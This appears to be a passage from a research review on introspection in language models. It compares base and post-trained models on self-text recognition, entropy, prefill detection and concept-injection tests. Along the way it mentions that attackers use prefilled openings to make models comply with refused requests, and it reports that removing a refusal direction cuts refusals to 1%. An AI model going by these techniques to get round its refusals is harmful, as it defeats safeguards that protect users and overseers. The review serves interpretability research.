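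The neurons tied to individual names are just as stable. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) located the neuron most closely tied to each of 200 names in Qwen2.5-7B. The instruct version had the same neuron for 190 of them. Disabling a name's neuron sharply reduced recall for that name in both versions but had little effect on a comparison name.

Post-training changes refusal much more. Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests and the instruct version refused 98%. Removing the instruct model's refusal direction cut its refusal rate to 1%, but removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. When the instruct model was given harmless requests, adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them, compared with 100% for its own direction.

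However, in a version of Llama that other developers had trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, the base direction still caused refusals on 85% of harmless requests. These experiments also concern harmful requests, and a model may decline questions about unfamiliar names through a different mechanism. They show that post-training can build or rebuild a way of refusing while leaving factual knowledge in place, but they don't show that it did so for questions about unfamiliar names.

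Part of what post-training adds may be little more than a manner of speaking. In the small model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the direction that separates declining from wrong answers broke down into features for hedging, apology and official politeness. Only one of these features produced the opening word that led the model to decline. The sparse autoencoder had no feature that marked an invented answer.

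Assistants with similar knowledge also differ in how readily they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama declined about 31% and Gemma only about 2.5%. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split for people's names, where some models often declined unfamiliar names and others always wrote a confident biography.

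In signal detection terms, the base model supplies the signal, which is evidence about whether a name is familiar, and post-training adds most of the habit of declining to answer and much of the bias towards or against doing so. This is again the mixed position, as with stated confidence, where Miao and Ungar found an accuracy direction that base models don't put into words. The connection between the signal and the habit is the least certain part, because a tuned model may combine many familiarity cues, including some it acquired after pretraining.

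## Recognising its own text

A base model already has information about which names it knows. Recognising its own writing is different, because an assistant's characteristic style doesn't exist until post-training produces it. Researchers have tested self-recognition explicitly, by asking a model whether it wrote a text, and implicitly, by checking whether it processes its own text differently from other text. Tuned models pass some tests of both kinds and base models pass almost none, but this doesn't necessarily mean that post-training builds a new mechanism.

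### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) make the most direct comparison of a chat model with its base model, in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They used four sets of texts. In three, the model summarised or extracted information from news stories and Wikipedia articles. In the fourth, it continued a passage that a person had begun, such as a Reddit post. Each of the model's texts had a human counterpart written for the same purpose.

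In the paired test, the model saw both texts with the source and the writing instructions, and had to say which it had written. Each pair appeared in both orders, so always choosing the first text would score 50%. The chat model picked its own text over the human one more often than chance in all four sets. In most comparisons, it also picked its own text over other AI models' texts.

However, the chat model's texts were usually longer than the others, and the model used length as a cue. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, the chat model lost most of its ability to distinguish its own texts from other AI models' texts. It could still distinguish them from human texts, though in most cases less accurately.

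The base model did little or no better than chance. It did worse on untrimmed news summaries than on trimmed ones, partly because it treated longer texts as someone else's, although its own were longer. Its answers reflected a real difference between the two sets, but it labelled the wrong set as its own. The chat model labelled the right one, which Ackerman and Panickssery take as a sign that post-training had taught it what its own output is like. This is suggestive, but there are only two ways to use a single cue like this, so a model that picked one at random would be right half the time.

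In the single-text test, the model saw one text and answered yes or no to whether it had written it. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the other author's, so a general tendency to answer "no" doesn't lower it. The table shows the scores against human texts.

| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| News highlights (CNN) | 57.2% | 50.0% |
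| One-sentence news summaries (BBC) | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers about Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of human texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model's score on the Wikipedia texts was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and its other scores were modest. On the one-sentence summaries, its score fell to 40.6%, significantly worse than chance, when it was given the summary without the article or the instructions. Removing the context made no difference on the continuations, which were much longer.

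A model could recognise its own text by checking how predictable the text is. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is low when a text is predictable to the model. In 99% of the continuation pairs, the chat model's own text had lower perplexity than the human one, so choosing the text with lower perplexity would have been right almost every time. Yet the chat model's choices in the paired test had almost no correlation with perplexity, so it apparently didn't use this cue.

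### A direction that controls the verdict

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for what the chat model does use to recognise its own text. They took 290 pairs of texts for which it had judged both authors correctly, and subtracted its average activations for the human texts from its average activations for its own texts. They also removed components linked to particular answer words, such as "A", "yes" and "me".

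Adding the resulting steering vector around layer 16 of 32 made the model claim authorship of nearly every text, and subtracting it made the model claim almost none. Asked an open question about who had written a news report on election lawsuits, the model normally suggested a journalist, but with the vector added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Removing the vector's direction from the model's activations cut its claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. An unrelated yes-or-no task was unaffected, so the direction doesn't simply make the model agree.

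The direction also affects how the model reads a text. Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the answer position. This changed the model's verdict, even in the paired test, where it had to choose between two texts.

The base model's activations along this direction were also higher for the chat model's texts than for human ones. But higher activation went with a higher probability of claiming to have written the text only in the chat model. Removing the direction did not change the base model's answers. The base model therefore represents some of the relevant stylistic differences but doesn't use them to judge authorship.

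This resembles the mixed position, but the correlations in the chat model were only about 0.1, so this direction carries a small part of whatever the model uses to recognise its own text. The signal may also have little to do with the self. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were rude or technical. A base model could represent that difference because its training data contains both kinds of text.

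A better classifier can extract far more information from a model's activations than appears in the model's answers. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear classifier on averaged activations to separate a model's short news summaries from human ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.99 even without the prompt that produced the summary, while perplexity without the prompt did no better than chance. But the classifier learned from labelled examples and compared the model's text only with human text, so it may have learned to detect AI writing in general, which is easier than recognising a particular model's writing.

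### What counts as a base model's own text

The base model's failure to recognise its own text is hard to interpret because a base model has no settled style to recognise. It continues a legal document like a lawyer and an angry forum post like an angry teenager, whereas an assistant answers most requests in much the same voice.

If pretraining worked perfectly, a model could not recognise its own text. Its samples would follow the same distribution as human text, so no detector could do better than 50%, even with complete information about the model. Real base models are imperfect, and their samples differ from human text in ways that could make recognition possible. But to use those differences, a model would have to identify its own prediction errors, and if it could fully anticipate them, it could also correct them and lower its loss.

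Showing a base model the assistant's text doesn't test whether it recognises its own writing, because the base model didn't write that text. Asking whether "you" wrote it is also ambiguous, since for a base model the speaker in a transcript may be any character. A prompt with several labelled texts might teach the model which style to call "mine". Success would then show that it can sort the texts, but it would have learned from the labels which style was its own.

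In a tuned model, the "self" also covers only part of what the network can write. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write news summaries as various characters, then asked it, in its default role as the Assistant, whether it had written them. It gave "me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same network had written both. It also claimed summaries by its base model about as confidently as its own. In its default role, the model therefore recognises text that the Assistant might plausibly have written. When told to be a pirate, it claimed pirate text instead.

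### Why some studies find no self-recognition

Two larger studies of tuned models found no reliable self-recognition. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), ten models wrote questions meant to reveal which model had answered them. Each model then had to pick its own answer from two, three or five candidates. Some did much better than chance, but others did much worse and often chose the same stronger models' answers over their own. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's about 30%.

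Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking the answer they considered best. When asked which answer they preferred, with no mention of authorship, the models made much the same pattern of choices. A strong model can therefore score well on such a test without recognising its own text.

In the more recent study, *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged whether it had written each text. The models were right 82.1% of the time on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Answering "no" every time would have scored 90%, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts.

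Accuracy mixes sensitivity with response bias, so this benchmark is less informative than it looks. Suppose a model says yes to 40% of its own texts and 16% of the others. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.84, or about 80%, and nearly four in five of its claims of authorship are wrong. Yet its d′ is 0.74, so its answers carry information about authorship. Scores below 90% don't rule out this kind of partial recognition, although Bai and colleagues found no positive evidence of it. Several models almost never said yes. GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that it was unwise to claim a text without being certain, which is a policy about when to answer yes.

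In the other task, the models had to pick the author of each text from a list of all ten models. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Between 94% and 98% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. This task also requires a model to know its own name, and in one case GPT-5 ruled itself out, reasoning that GPT-5 had not yet been released.

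These results conflict less with Ackerman and Panickssery's than they seem to. Ackerman and Panickssery's chat model could mainly tell its own text from human writing, and it largely failed to tell it from other AI models' text once the texts were equally long. Bai and colleagues used only AI writers. Assistants may write so similarly that a model can recognise assistant-like text but not pick out its own. An explicit verdict also depends on how readily the model attributes text to itself, which name it uses for itself and how highly it rates the text. Researchers can avoid these complications by measuring how a model processes text without asking it anything.

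### Lower output entropy on its own text

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) uses output entropy, H, which applies the entropy formula from the section on stated confidence to a model's probabilities for the next token. H is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, H is 0.69 nats, and if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's median output entropy was 0.02 nats when it wrote chat responses and 1.74 nats when it read ordinary web pages.

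That difference could come from the chat format or the subject matter, so G. and Lindsey ran a more controlled test. Five instruct models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?" Each model then read all the answers as if they were in its own assistant turn, while the researchers measured its entropy at each token.

Every model had lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This can't be because one model writes especially predictable prose, since all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The pattern also held when G. and Lindsey told all five models to write and read in the same persona, either a pirate or a scientist.

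Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers even when they appeared in the user's turn or with no chat format, and presenting them in the assistant turn lowered it further. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such gap on the same texts. However, those answers came from the tuned model, so the comparison shows that the gap comes from post-training but doesn't show whether the base model would respond differently to its own text.

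The gap grew with model size, from zero or slightly negative at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Each size class contained only two or three models from different developers, so the trend could partly reflect differences in training. The gap was also far smaller than the difference between chat and web text, so most of that difference must have other causes.

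G. and Lindsey also tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of training. This time each checkpoint read its own answers, along with those of the five instruct models.

| Checkpoint | Entropy on own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base | No clear difference |
| After SFT | Lower in the assistant turn, higher in the user's turn and without a chat format |
| After DPO | Lower in all three formats |
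| After RL | Lower in all three, with a somewhat wider gap |

The gap's early appearance is surprising because SFT and DPO, as Olmo's developers used them, train on other models' responses. One argument for the acquisition hypothesis is that tracking itself helps a network only once it trains on its own responses. Either such training isn't necessary for self-recognition, or the gap has a simpler cause than self-recognition.

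### What the tuned model inherits

To find the cause, G. and Lindsey studied how a model reacts to surprise. A token's surprise, S, is the model's loss on it, so a token the model gave a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats.

They took a fixed context in which the model's output entropy was H. They appended one token, chosen from anywhere between the likeliest candidates and the unlikely ones, and measured the entropy H′ of the next prediction. Repeating this with many tokens and contexts gave an approximately linear relation:

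(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

When a model samples from its own unmodified probabilities, the average surprise of the next token equals H, so S − H is how far a token's surprise exceeds that average. The slope a measures how strongly entropy responds to this excess, and the intercept β is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

If H is 1 nat, a is 0.3 and β is 0, a token with a surprise of 1 leaves the entropy at 1, and a token with a surprise of 2 raises it to 1.3. If β is −0.5, the same tokens give entropies of 0.5 and 0.8. Both models are less certain after the more surprising token, but the second model's entropy is 0.5 nats lower in either case.

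G. and Lindsey fitted the relation in three conditions: the base model on web text, the instruct model on web text, and the instruct model at the start of its response to a chat question. The slope was similar in all three. The intercept was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat condition.

The slope seems to be inherited. It helps a model predict human text, because a run of unexpected words suggests that the text is unusual and more surprises are coming. G. and Lindsey saw the same tendency when the base model wrote its own text. Sampling at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, made its entropy fall as the text went on, while at a temperature of 1 entropy stayed roughly flat.

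The negative intercept looks new, but the evidence for this is weaker. The experiment did not test the base model on chat-formatted text. The chat measurements also all came from the first token of a response, while the web measurements came from passages of ordinary text. That first token may determine much of what follows, which could lower entropy for reasons unrelated to post-training. Testing the base model at the same position would show how much of the change post-training caused.

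Interventions support the role of surprise. G. and Lindsey found activations that tracked how surprising the latest token was, in both the base and instruct models. Steering towards high surprise raised output entropy, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. They also found activations that tracked output entropy itself, but steering along those hardly changed the output.

### Reports that someone else began the answer

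A model can also notice that it didn't write some of the words in its own turn. Developers and users can write the beginning of an assistant's response and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Attackers use it to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and safety researchers use it to put a model in situations it would rarely reach by itself.

When G. and Lindsey asked instruct models to "think of a food", most responses named the same few foods. The base model's answers were much more varied. When the researchers started the instruct model's answer with "Haggis is", its entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after this open request than after a request to describe haggis. In the base model the reverse was true, perhaps because naming any food narrowed what could follow. The instruct model's topic seems to be set before it writes, and an opening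 on a different topic disrupts its predictions.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could also report such openings. The researchers told it that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its response, and asked it to finish the answer, analyse it and give a verdict. To see how it reached the verdict, they edited its cache, where the attention layers store a key vector and a value vector for every position as the model reads. The key determines how much later positions attend to that position, and the value holds the information they copy from it. Replacing the stored vectors at the user's question changes what the model can later retrieve about the question without changing the visible text.

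In one version of the test, the model freely chose a food and correctly reported that nobody had begun its answer. When the researchers replaced the vectors for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", the model reported that its opening had been prefilled, as if it had meant to write about haggis and found something else. They could produce such a false report in all eight subject areas they tried, though the result depended on when they made the swap.

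The researchers also did the reverse in five areas where the model reliably detected prefilled openings. For example, they began its answer with "Haggis is" and then swapped in the vectors from the request to describe haggis. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, it was 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the other four. The model's report therefore depends on comparing the answer with something stored at the question, probably its intended topic.

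The swap still worked when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis. Surprise, by contrast, affects entropy as the model reads each token. The explicit report must therefore involve a comparison that the model makes when it produces its verdict.

As a further check, G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into a part that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy and a part that did not. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the whole effect. This shows that the retrieved information isn't surprise, though the comparison could still produce something like a surprise signal later in the network.

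*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a related test on Claude models. The researcher asked the model which word came to mind as it read an unrelated sentence, forced its answer to be a random word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. But if the researcher had first added the steering vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it.

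Neither adding the vector after the forced word nor adding a vector for a different word had this effect. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier activations to determine whether it meant to say something. In Claude Opus 4.1, the intervention worked best slightly past the middle of the network, whereas reports of injected concepts were most accurate when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

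Such a check could plausibly come from either pretraining or post-training. Comparing a token with earlier predictions helps a model judge how predictable a text is, which is useful in pretraining. In post-training, Anthropic trains Claude to resist prefilled openings that are out of character, which directly rewards noticing them. Neither experiment included a base model, so they don't show which one produced the check.

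*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some recent models can identify inserted text when asked but rarely mention it unprompted, and that they often rely on superficial cues such as style or hidden formatting.

### How far entropy explains explicit claims

Explicit and implicit recognition may still influence each other. For 22 characters, G. compared the Assistant's entropy on each character's summaries with that character's own entropy on them. The Assistant was less likely to claim the summaries as its own when the gap was larger (correlation −0.81).

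G. also steered the model along a direction linked to the entropy of upcoming predictions. Steering towards low entropy raised the probability of "me" to about 0.99, and steering towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05, whether the model or a human had written the summary. In signal detection terms, steering changed the model's response bias and removed its sensitivity. Entropy can evidently make the model more or less likely to claim a text as its own, but this experiment doesn't show that the model uses entropy to tell its own texts from others.

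Famous passages suggest that the model doesn't recognise its own text by familiarity alone. It has memorised Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, so it predicts them with very low entropy, yet it almost never identifies them as its own writing.

### Whether post-training only narrows the output

A simpler explanation of the entropy gap is that post-training makes the model's output less varied, and any model with less varied output will predict its own text better than text written by others. This would not require a new form of recognition.

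G. and Lindsey reply that entropy drops most in the assistant turn and on the model's own text. This rules out the possibility that the model's predictions narrowed equally everywhere, but a model whose predictions had narrowed mainly in its role as an assistant could show the same pattern.

For example, suppose a base model gives two possible continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another author chooses each half the time. The model's entropy is 0.67 nats and its average surprise at the other author's choices is 0.71, so its excess surprise is only 0.04. If post-training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the model's entropy falls to 0.33 but its average surprise at the same author rises to 1.20, so the excess grows to 0.88. In both cases, the excess averages zero on text the model samples from its own probabilities.

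Because of the inherited slope, excess surprise raises entropy, so the narrowed model becomes less certain when it reads the other author's text and stays confident when it reads its own. G. and Lindsey suggest a similar process, in which training raises the model's confidence in the assistant turn, so its own tokens surprise it less, which lowers its entropy further. This could also explain how SFT and DPO produce the gap without training the model on its own responses.

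Some of the evidence fits this account less well. Small instruct models have also been post-trained but show no gap. G. and Lindsey had one instruct model read conversations in which the assistant's turns were either its own or came from a much smaller Qwen model. The directions that tracked surprise and entropy were nearly perpendicular in the two cases, although the model and the chat format were the same. That looks like more than a change in confidence. But the smaller model's answers may also have differed in quality, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

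Comparing the stages of training doesn't settle whether narrowing causes the entropy gap. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT caused most of the loss of variety, which fits with the entropy gap appearing at that stage. But RL then restored about 4% of the base model's variety, whereas in the 32-billion-parameter model RL widened the entropy gap. Besides using models of different sizes, the two studies measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in the meaning of whole answers, not the spread of token probabilities. The Olmo models trained with RL alone would make a better test, because they kept about 93% of the base model's variety. If narrowing causes the gap, they should show very little gap.

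On present evidence, narrowing and the inherited response to surprise could together explain much of the entropy gap. The gap still meets this report's definition of self-monitoring, because the model's output depends on whether the text is its own. But the model doesn't have to represent the text as "mine" for the gap to appear.

Narrowing explains the explicit claims less well. A model that judged authorship only by predictability would have no basis for denying that it wrote Shakespeare's work, and Ackerman and Panickssery's chat model hardly used predictability. To say "I wrote this", a model has to connect a particular style, or a stored intention, with the character that says "I". Post-training supplies both the style and the character, so the acquisition hypothesis fits this case better than it fits calibration or the recognition of names. But post-training could create this kind of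 self-recognition by giving the model something to recognise, without building a new mechanism for introspection.

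## Reporting an injected concept at each stage of training

When a model judges whether it wrote a text, it can look for clues in the text. In a concept injection test, the researcher changes the model's activations but not the words, so any evidence of the change is inside the network. Base models fail the standard version of this test, and in one family of models a single stage of post-training seems to enable them to pass. This is the most direct evidence for the acquisition hypothesis, although it has other possible explanations.

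### How the test works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey first made a steering vector for each of 50 words. For "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words to remove what all such requests have in common.

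In the test, the user explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so in half of the trials. The model's turn reads "Ok." The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. In an injection trial, the researcher adds a multiple of the bread vector at every token from just before this question to the end of the reply. In a control trial, the text is the same but the researcher adds nothing.

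Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A trial counted as a success if the reply was coherent, claimed to notice an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a strong enough "bread" vector makes a model write about bread whether or not it notices the injection. After writing about bread for no reason, the model could infer from its own words that something is wrong.

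Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The first is that the model's description of its state must be accurate. The second is grounding, which means that a different state would have led to a different description. An assistant that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to do so is accurate but not grounded. The third is internality, which means that the state must not influence the description through words the model has already written.

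The fourth criterion is that the model must have a metacognitive representation of the state, meaning that it represents being in the state and isn't only influenced by it. Suppose a researcher injects the concept "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the stock phrase "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because the injected vector makes that word likely. Asking whether the model notices anything unusual is a better test, because there is no obvious reason the vector would make the word "yes" more likely. Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

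### Results for Claude and for base models

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. No released Claude model in the study claimed to notice a thought in any of 100 control trials. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It noticed random vectors only once they were about four times as large as the concept vectors, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

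The explanation in the prompt also helps the model report an injected concept. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

In Lindsey's experiments, base models often claimed to notice a thought in control trials, and none had a net score (the success rate minus the false-alarm rate) above zero. A success requires naming the right concept, but any claim to notice a thought in a control trial counts as a false alarm, so the score penalizes models that often make such claims. For example, a base model that claimed to notice a thought in 40% of control trials and 60% of injection trials, but named the right concept in only 15% of injection trials, would have a net score of −25 points despite a d′ of 0.51. Lindsey's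 result therefore shows that base models don't succeed at the full task of detecting and naming the concept, but it doesn't rule out some sensitivity to injection.

Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions of the Claude models, which Anthropic made from the same base models as the released versions. Their post-training discourages refusals and puts less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some helpful-only versions had many false alarms, but those of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had significantly more successes than false alarms. Some older released models tended to avoid introspective exercises, and their helpful-only versions did better. Differences between a released model and its helpful-only version must come from post-training, but differences between one Claude model and another could also come from pretraining.

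### Where discrimination first appears

Macar, Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* by applying the same scoring rule to trials with and without an injection. They counted any coherent claim to notice an injected thought as a yes, even if the model didn't name the concept.

The base and official instruct versions of Gemma 3 27B differed mainly in their rates of false alarms. The base version output "yes" in 42.3% of control trials and in 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at every strength except the highest. The instruct version output "yes" in no control trials and in about 38% of injection trials.

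In signal detection terms, the base model's d′ is between −0.07 and −0.02, effectively zero. The instruct model's d′ is infinite if its false-alarm rate is exactly zero, and about 2.0 if the rate is 1%. At a 1% rate, its response bias c is 1.3, compared with 0.2 for the base model, so its threshold for answering yes is also much higher. But a higher threshold alone can't explain the change, because a model with a d′ of zero that answers yes in 1% of control trials will also answer yes in 1% of injection trials.

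The base model's yes rate may simply reflect the prompt, which states that half of the trials include an injection. A text predictor with no other evidence should write "yes" about half the time. The base model may also treat the prompt as fiction, because it has no default role as an assistant. When Macar and colleagues asked the instruct model to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state, or presented the test as a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, it too described injections that had not happened.

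The instruct model gave no false alarms in trials numbered 1 to 10, but certain other numbers caused false reports. For example, labelling the trial "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to claim that it had detected a thought about apples.

Macar and colleagues tested every public checkpoint of Olmo 3.1 32B to find out at which stage of post-training the model starts to distinguish trials with an injected concept from trials without one. The base model and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both had high false-alarm rates and did not distinguish the two. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), false alarms fell to about zero, and the model still detected some injections. At one representative setting, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was −11.5 percentage points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO. Since the DPO checkpoint had almost no false alarms, it must have detected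 about one injection in ten.

The negative score after SFT seems to mean that injecting a concept made the model less likely to report one. This may be partly due to the grading, which counts garbled replies as "no". Strong steering garbles some replies, which lowers the yes rate only in injection trials. The drop is larger for models that often say yes, so the scores of base and SFT models may understate a small real sensitivity to injection.

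### What kind of training produces it

Macar and colleagues then ran their own short training experiments. They drew 5,000 preference pairs at random from Olmo's DPO data and trained a small set of added weights on them for one pass. They started from the SFT checkpoint except where marked in the table.

| Training | Detection minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None (official SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 |
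| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT checkpoint | +14.3 |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred responses, with a similar penalty | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected responses | −16.2 |
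| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 |

The effect appears to depend on the contrast between better and worse responses. It persists when the loss function changes and doesn't require SFT first. Training the model to imitate the preferred responses doesn't produce the effect, with or without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The subject of the pairs matters much less. Macar and colleagues sorted Olmo's data into eight domains, such as code, mathematics and safety. Leaving out any one domain still gave a score between +8.3 and +14.2, so no single domain is necessary. Training on only one domain gave between +3.8 and +14.9, and they conclude that any one domain is sufficient. A caption in the paper states the opposite, but every score is positive. The evidence is weakest for safety data alone, which scored +3.8 with an uncertainty of ±2.7. Code alone gave +8.3, and multilingual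 data alone did as well as the full mixture.

This training seems unlikely to teach introspection. Nobody injects a vector during DPO, so no pair can reward the model for noticing one, and a preference between two pieces of code has no evident connection with reporting an internal state. The successful run and the shuffled run used the same responses and differed only in which response in each pair was labeled as preferred. That difference amounts to at most one bit per pair, or about 600 bytes in total. If quick learning suggests a latent ability, this looks like elicitation.

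DPO might instead teach the model not to make unsupported claims. If the rejected responses contain more of these claims than the preferred ones, training on the contrast makes them less likely in general, including claims to detect thoughts that aren't there. SFT only raises the probability of good responses and does not directly lower that of bad ones, which could explain why it fails. But a general reluctance to make claims would lower the yes rate in injection trials too. If some yes answers survive there but almost none survive in control trials, injection must already affect the model in a way that favours yes. DPO would then be removing the false alarms that had hidden this effect.

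The effect was much weaker in Gemma. Macar and colleagues used DPO to train the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which had scored −2.7, on 5,000 of Olmo's preference pairs. They varied β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The score rose to +4.6 with β at 0.005 but fell to −4.9 with β at 0.1, the value that worked best for Olmo. The official instruct model scored +38.2, so Google's post-training must contribute something that this DPO training does not. Olmo's results also varied with β, and its score was −0.3 with β at 0.5. Whether DPO produces detection therefore depends on the model and the training settings.

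### Whether steering pushes any answer towards yes

A common objection is that injection might make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much injection shifted the log-odds of yes against no, both when they asked about an injected thought and when they asked unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and their average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

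*Introspection or entropy?*, a 2026 forum post, extends the comparison to 14 open models from five families. On average, injection shifted the log-odds about equally on the detection question and the factual questions, although the shift on the detection question was 4.1 larger in one model and 2.8 smaller in another. The post also reports a test with inverted questions, such as "Is the Earth round?", where the right answer is yes. Injection tended to weaken the right answer, whereas a general bias towards yes would have strengthened it. Injection usually moved the log-odds towards zero, whichever answer a model favoured beforehand, and the post concludes that injection mainly makes models less certain.

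This account could explain the results by stage even if post-training adds no new sensitivity to injection. Suppose injection halves the log-odds of yes against no, whatever the question. A model that says yes in 42.3% of control trials would say yes in 46% of injection trials, a difference that is easy to miss. A model that says yes in 1% of control trials would rise to 9%, which is about what Olmo's DPO checkpoint achieves. Post-training would then have added only a firm default answer of no, and anything that weakened a firm answer would look like detection. The earlier argument that a change in bias can't create discrimination doesn't rule this out, because it holds only if the effect of injection doesn't depend on the default answer.

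But halving the log-odds isn't enough to explain Gemma's instruct model. To raise its yes rate from 1% to 38%, injection would have to remove about 90% of the log-odds. If it had the same effect on every question, a model that began with odds of about 20,000 to 1 against the Earth being flat would agree that it is flat about a quarter of the time.

An effect that large should be easy to see on factual questions. Lindsey injected the same vectors into Opus 4.1 while asking 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. *Introspection or entropy?* objects that counting answers can miss a large change in log-odds when yes starts out very unlikely. The objection is fair if injection halves the log-odds, because the probability of a yes to the flat-Earth question would still be below 1%, but it is much less convincing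 if injection reduces them by 90%.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the odds of yes against no at the intermediate layers of two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On factual questions, injection lowered these odds, whereas a loss of certainty would have raised them. On the detection question, injection often raised the odds 10- to 1,000-fold in the middle layers, even in trials where the model answered no.

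But questions that more closely resembled the injection prompt produced false claims. At one of the best settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald attribute the results at those layers to a bias specific to this kind of prompt. At the layers they consider informative, Qwen reported an injection in itself more often than it said yes to any control question. These models therefore seem to detect some injections, but the raw detection rate overstates how often they do.

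A researcher behind *Latent Introspection* (2026) also replied in the comments on the forum post that the post's experiments left the steering on while the model answered, so the vector could distort the answer directly. *Latent Introspection* applied the vector only to an earlier part of the conversation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could still detect the injection when the prompt explained how it might access its earlier states, and its answers to control questions shifted less. Lederman and Mahowald also switched the vector off before the model answered, and Qwen3-235B detected injections about as often as before. The forum post's main comparison also averages over seven layers and five strengths, which could easily hide an effect confined to a few layers. Detection in Qwen3-235B ranged from 54% to under 4% depending on the injection layer.

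Loss of certainty therefore looks like a good explanation for many small models but a poor one for the largest. It could still explain the differences between Olmo's checkpoints, where the effects are small. Asking each checkpoint factual and inverted questions under the same injections would help test this. If DPO only makes the default answer firmer, injection should weaken the model's answers to those questions just as much.

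### Detecting something without knowing what

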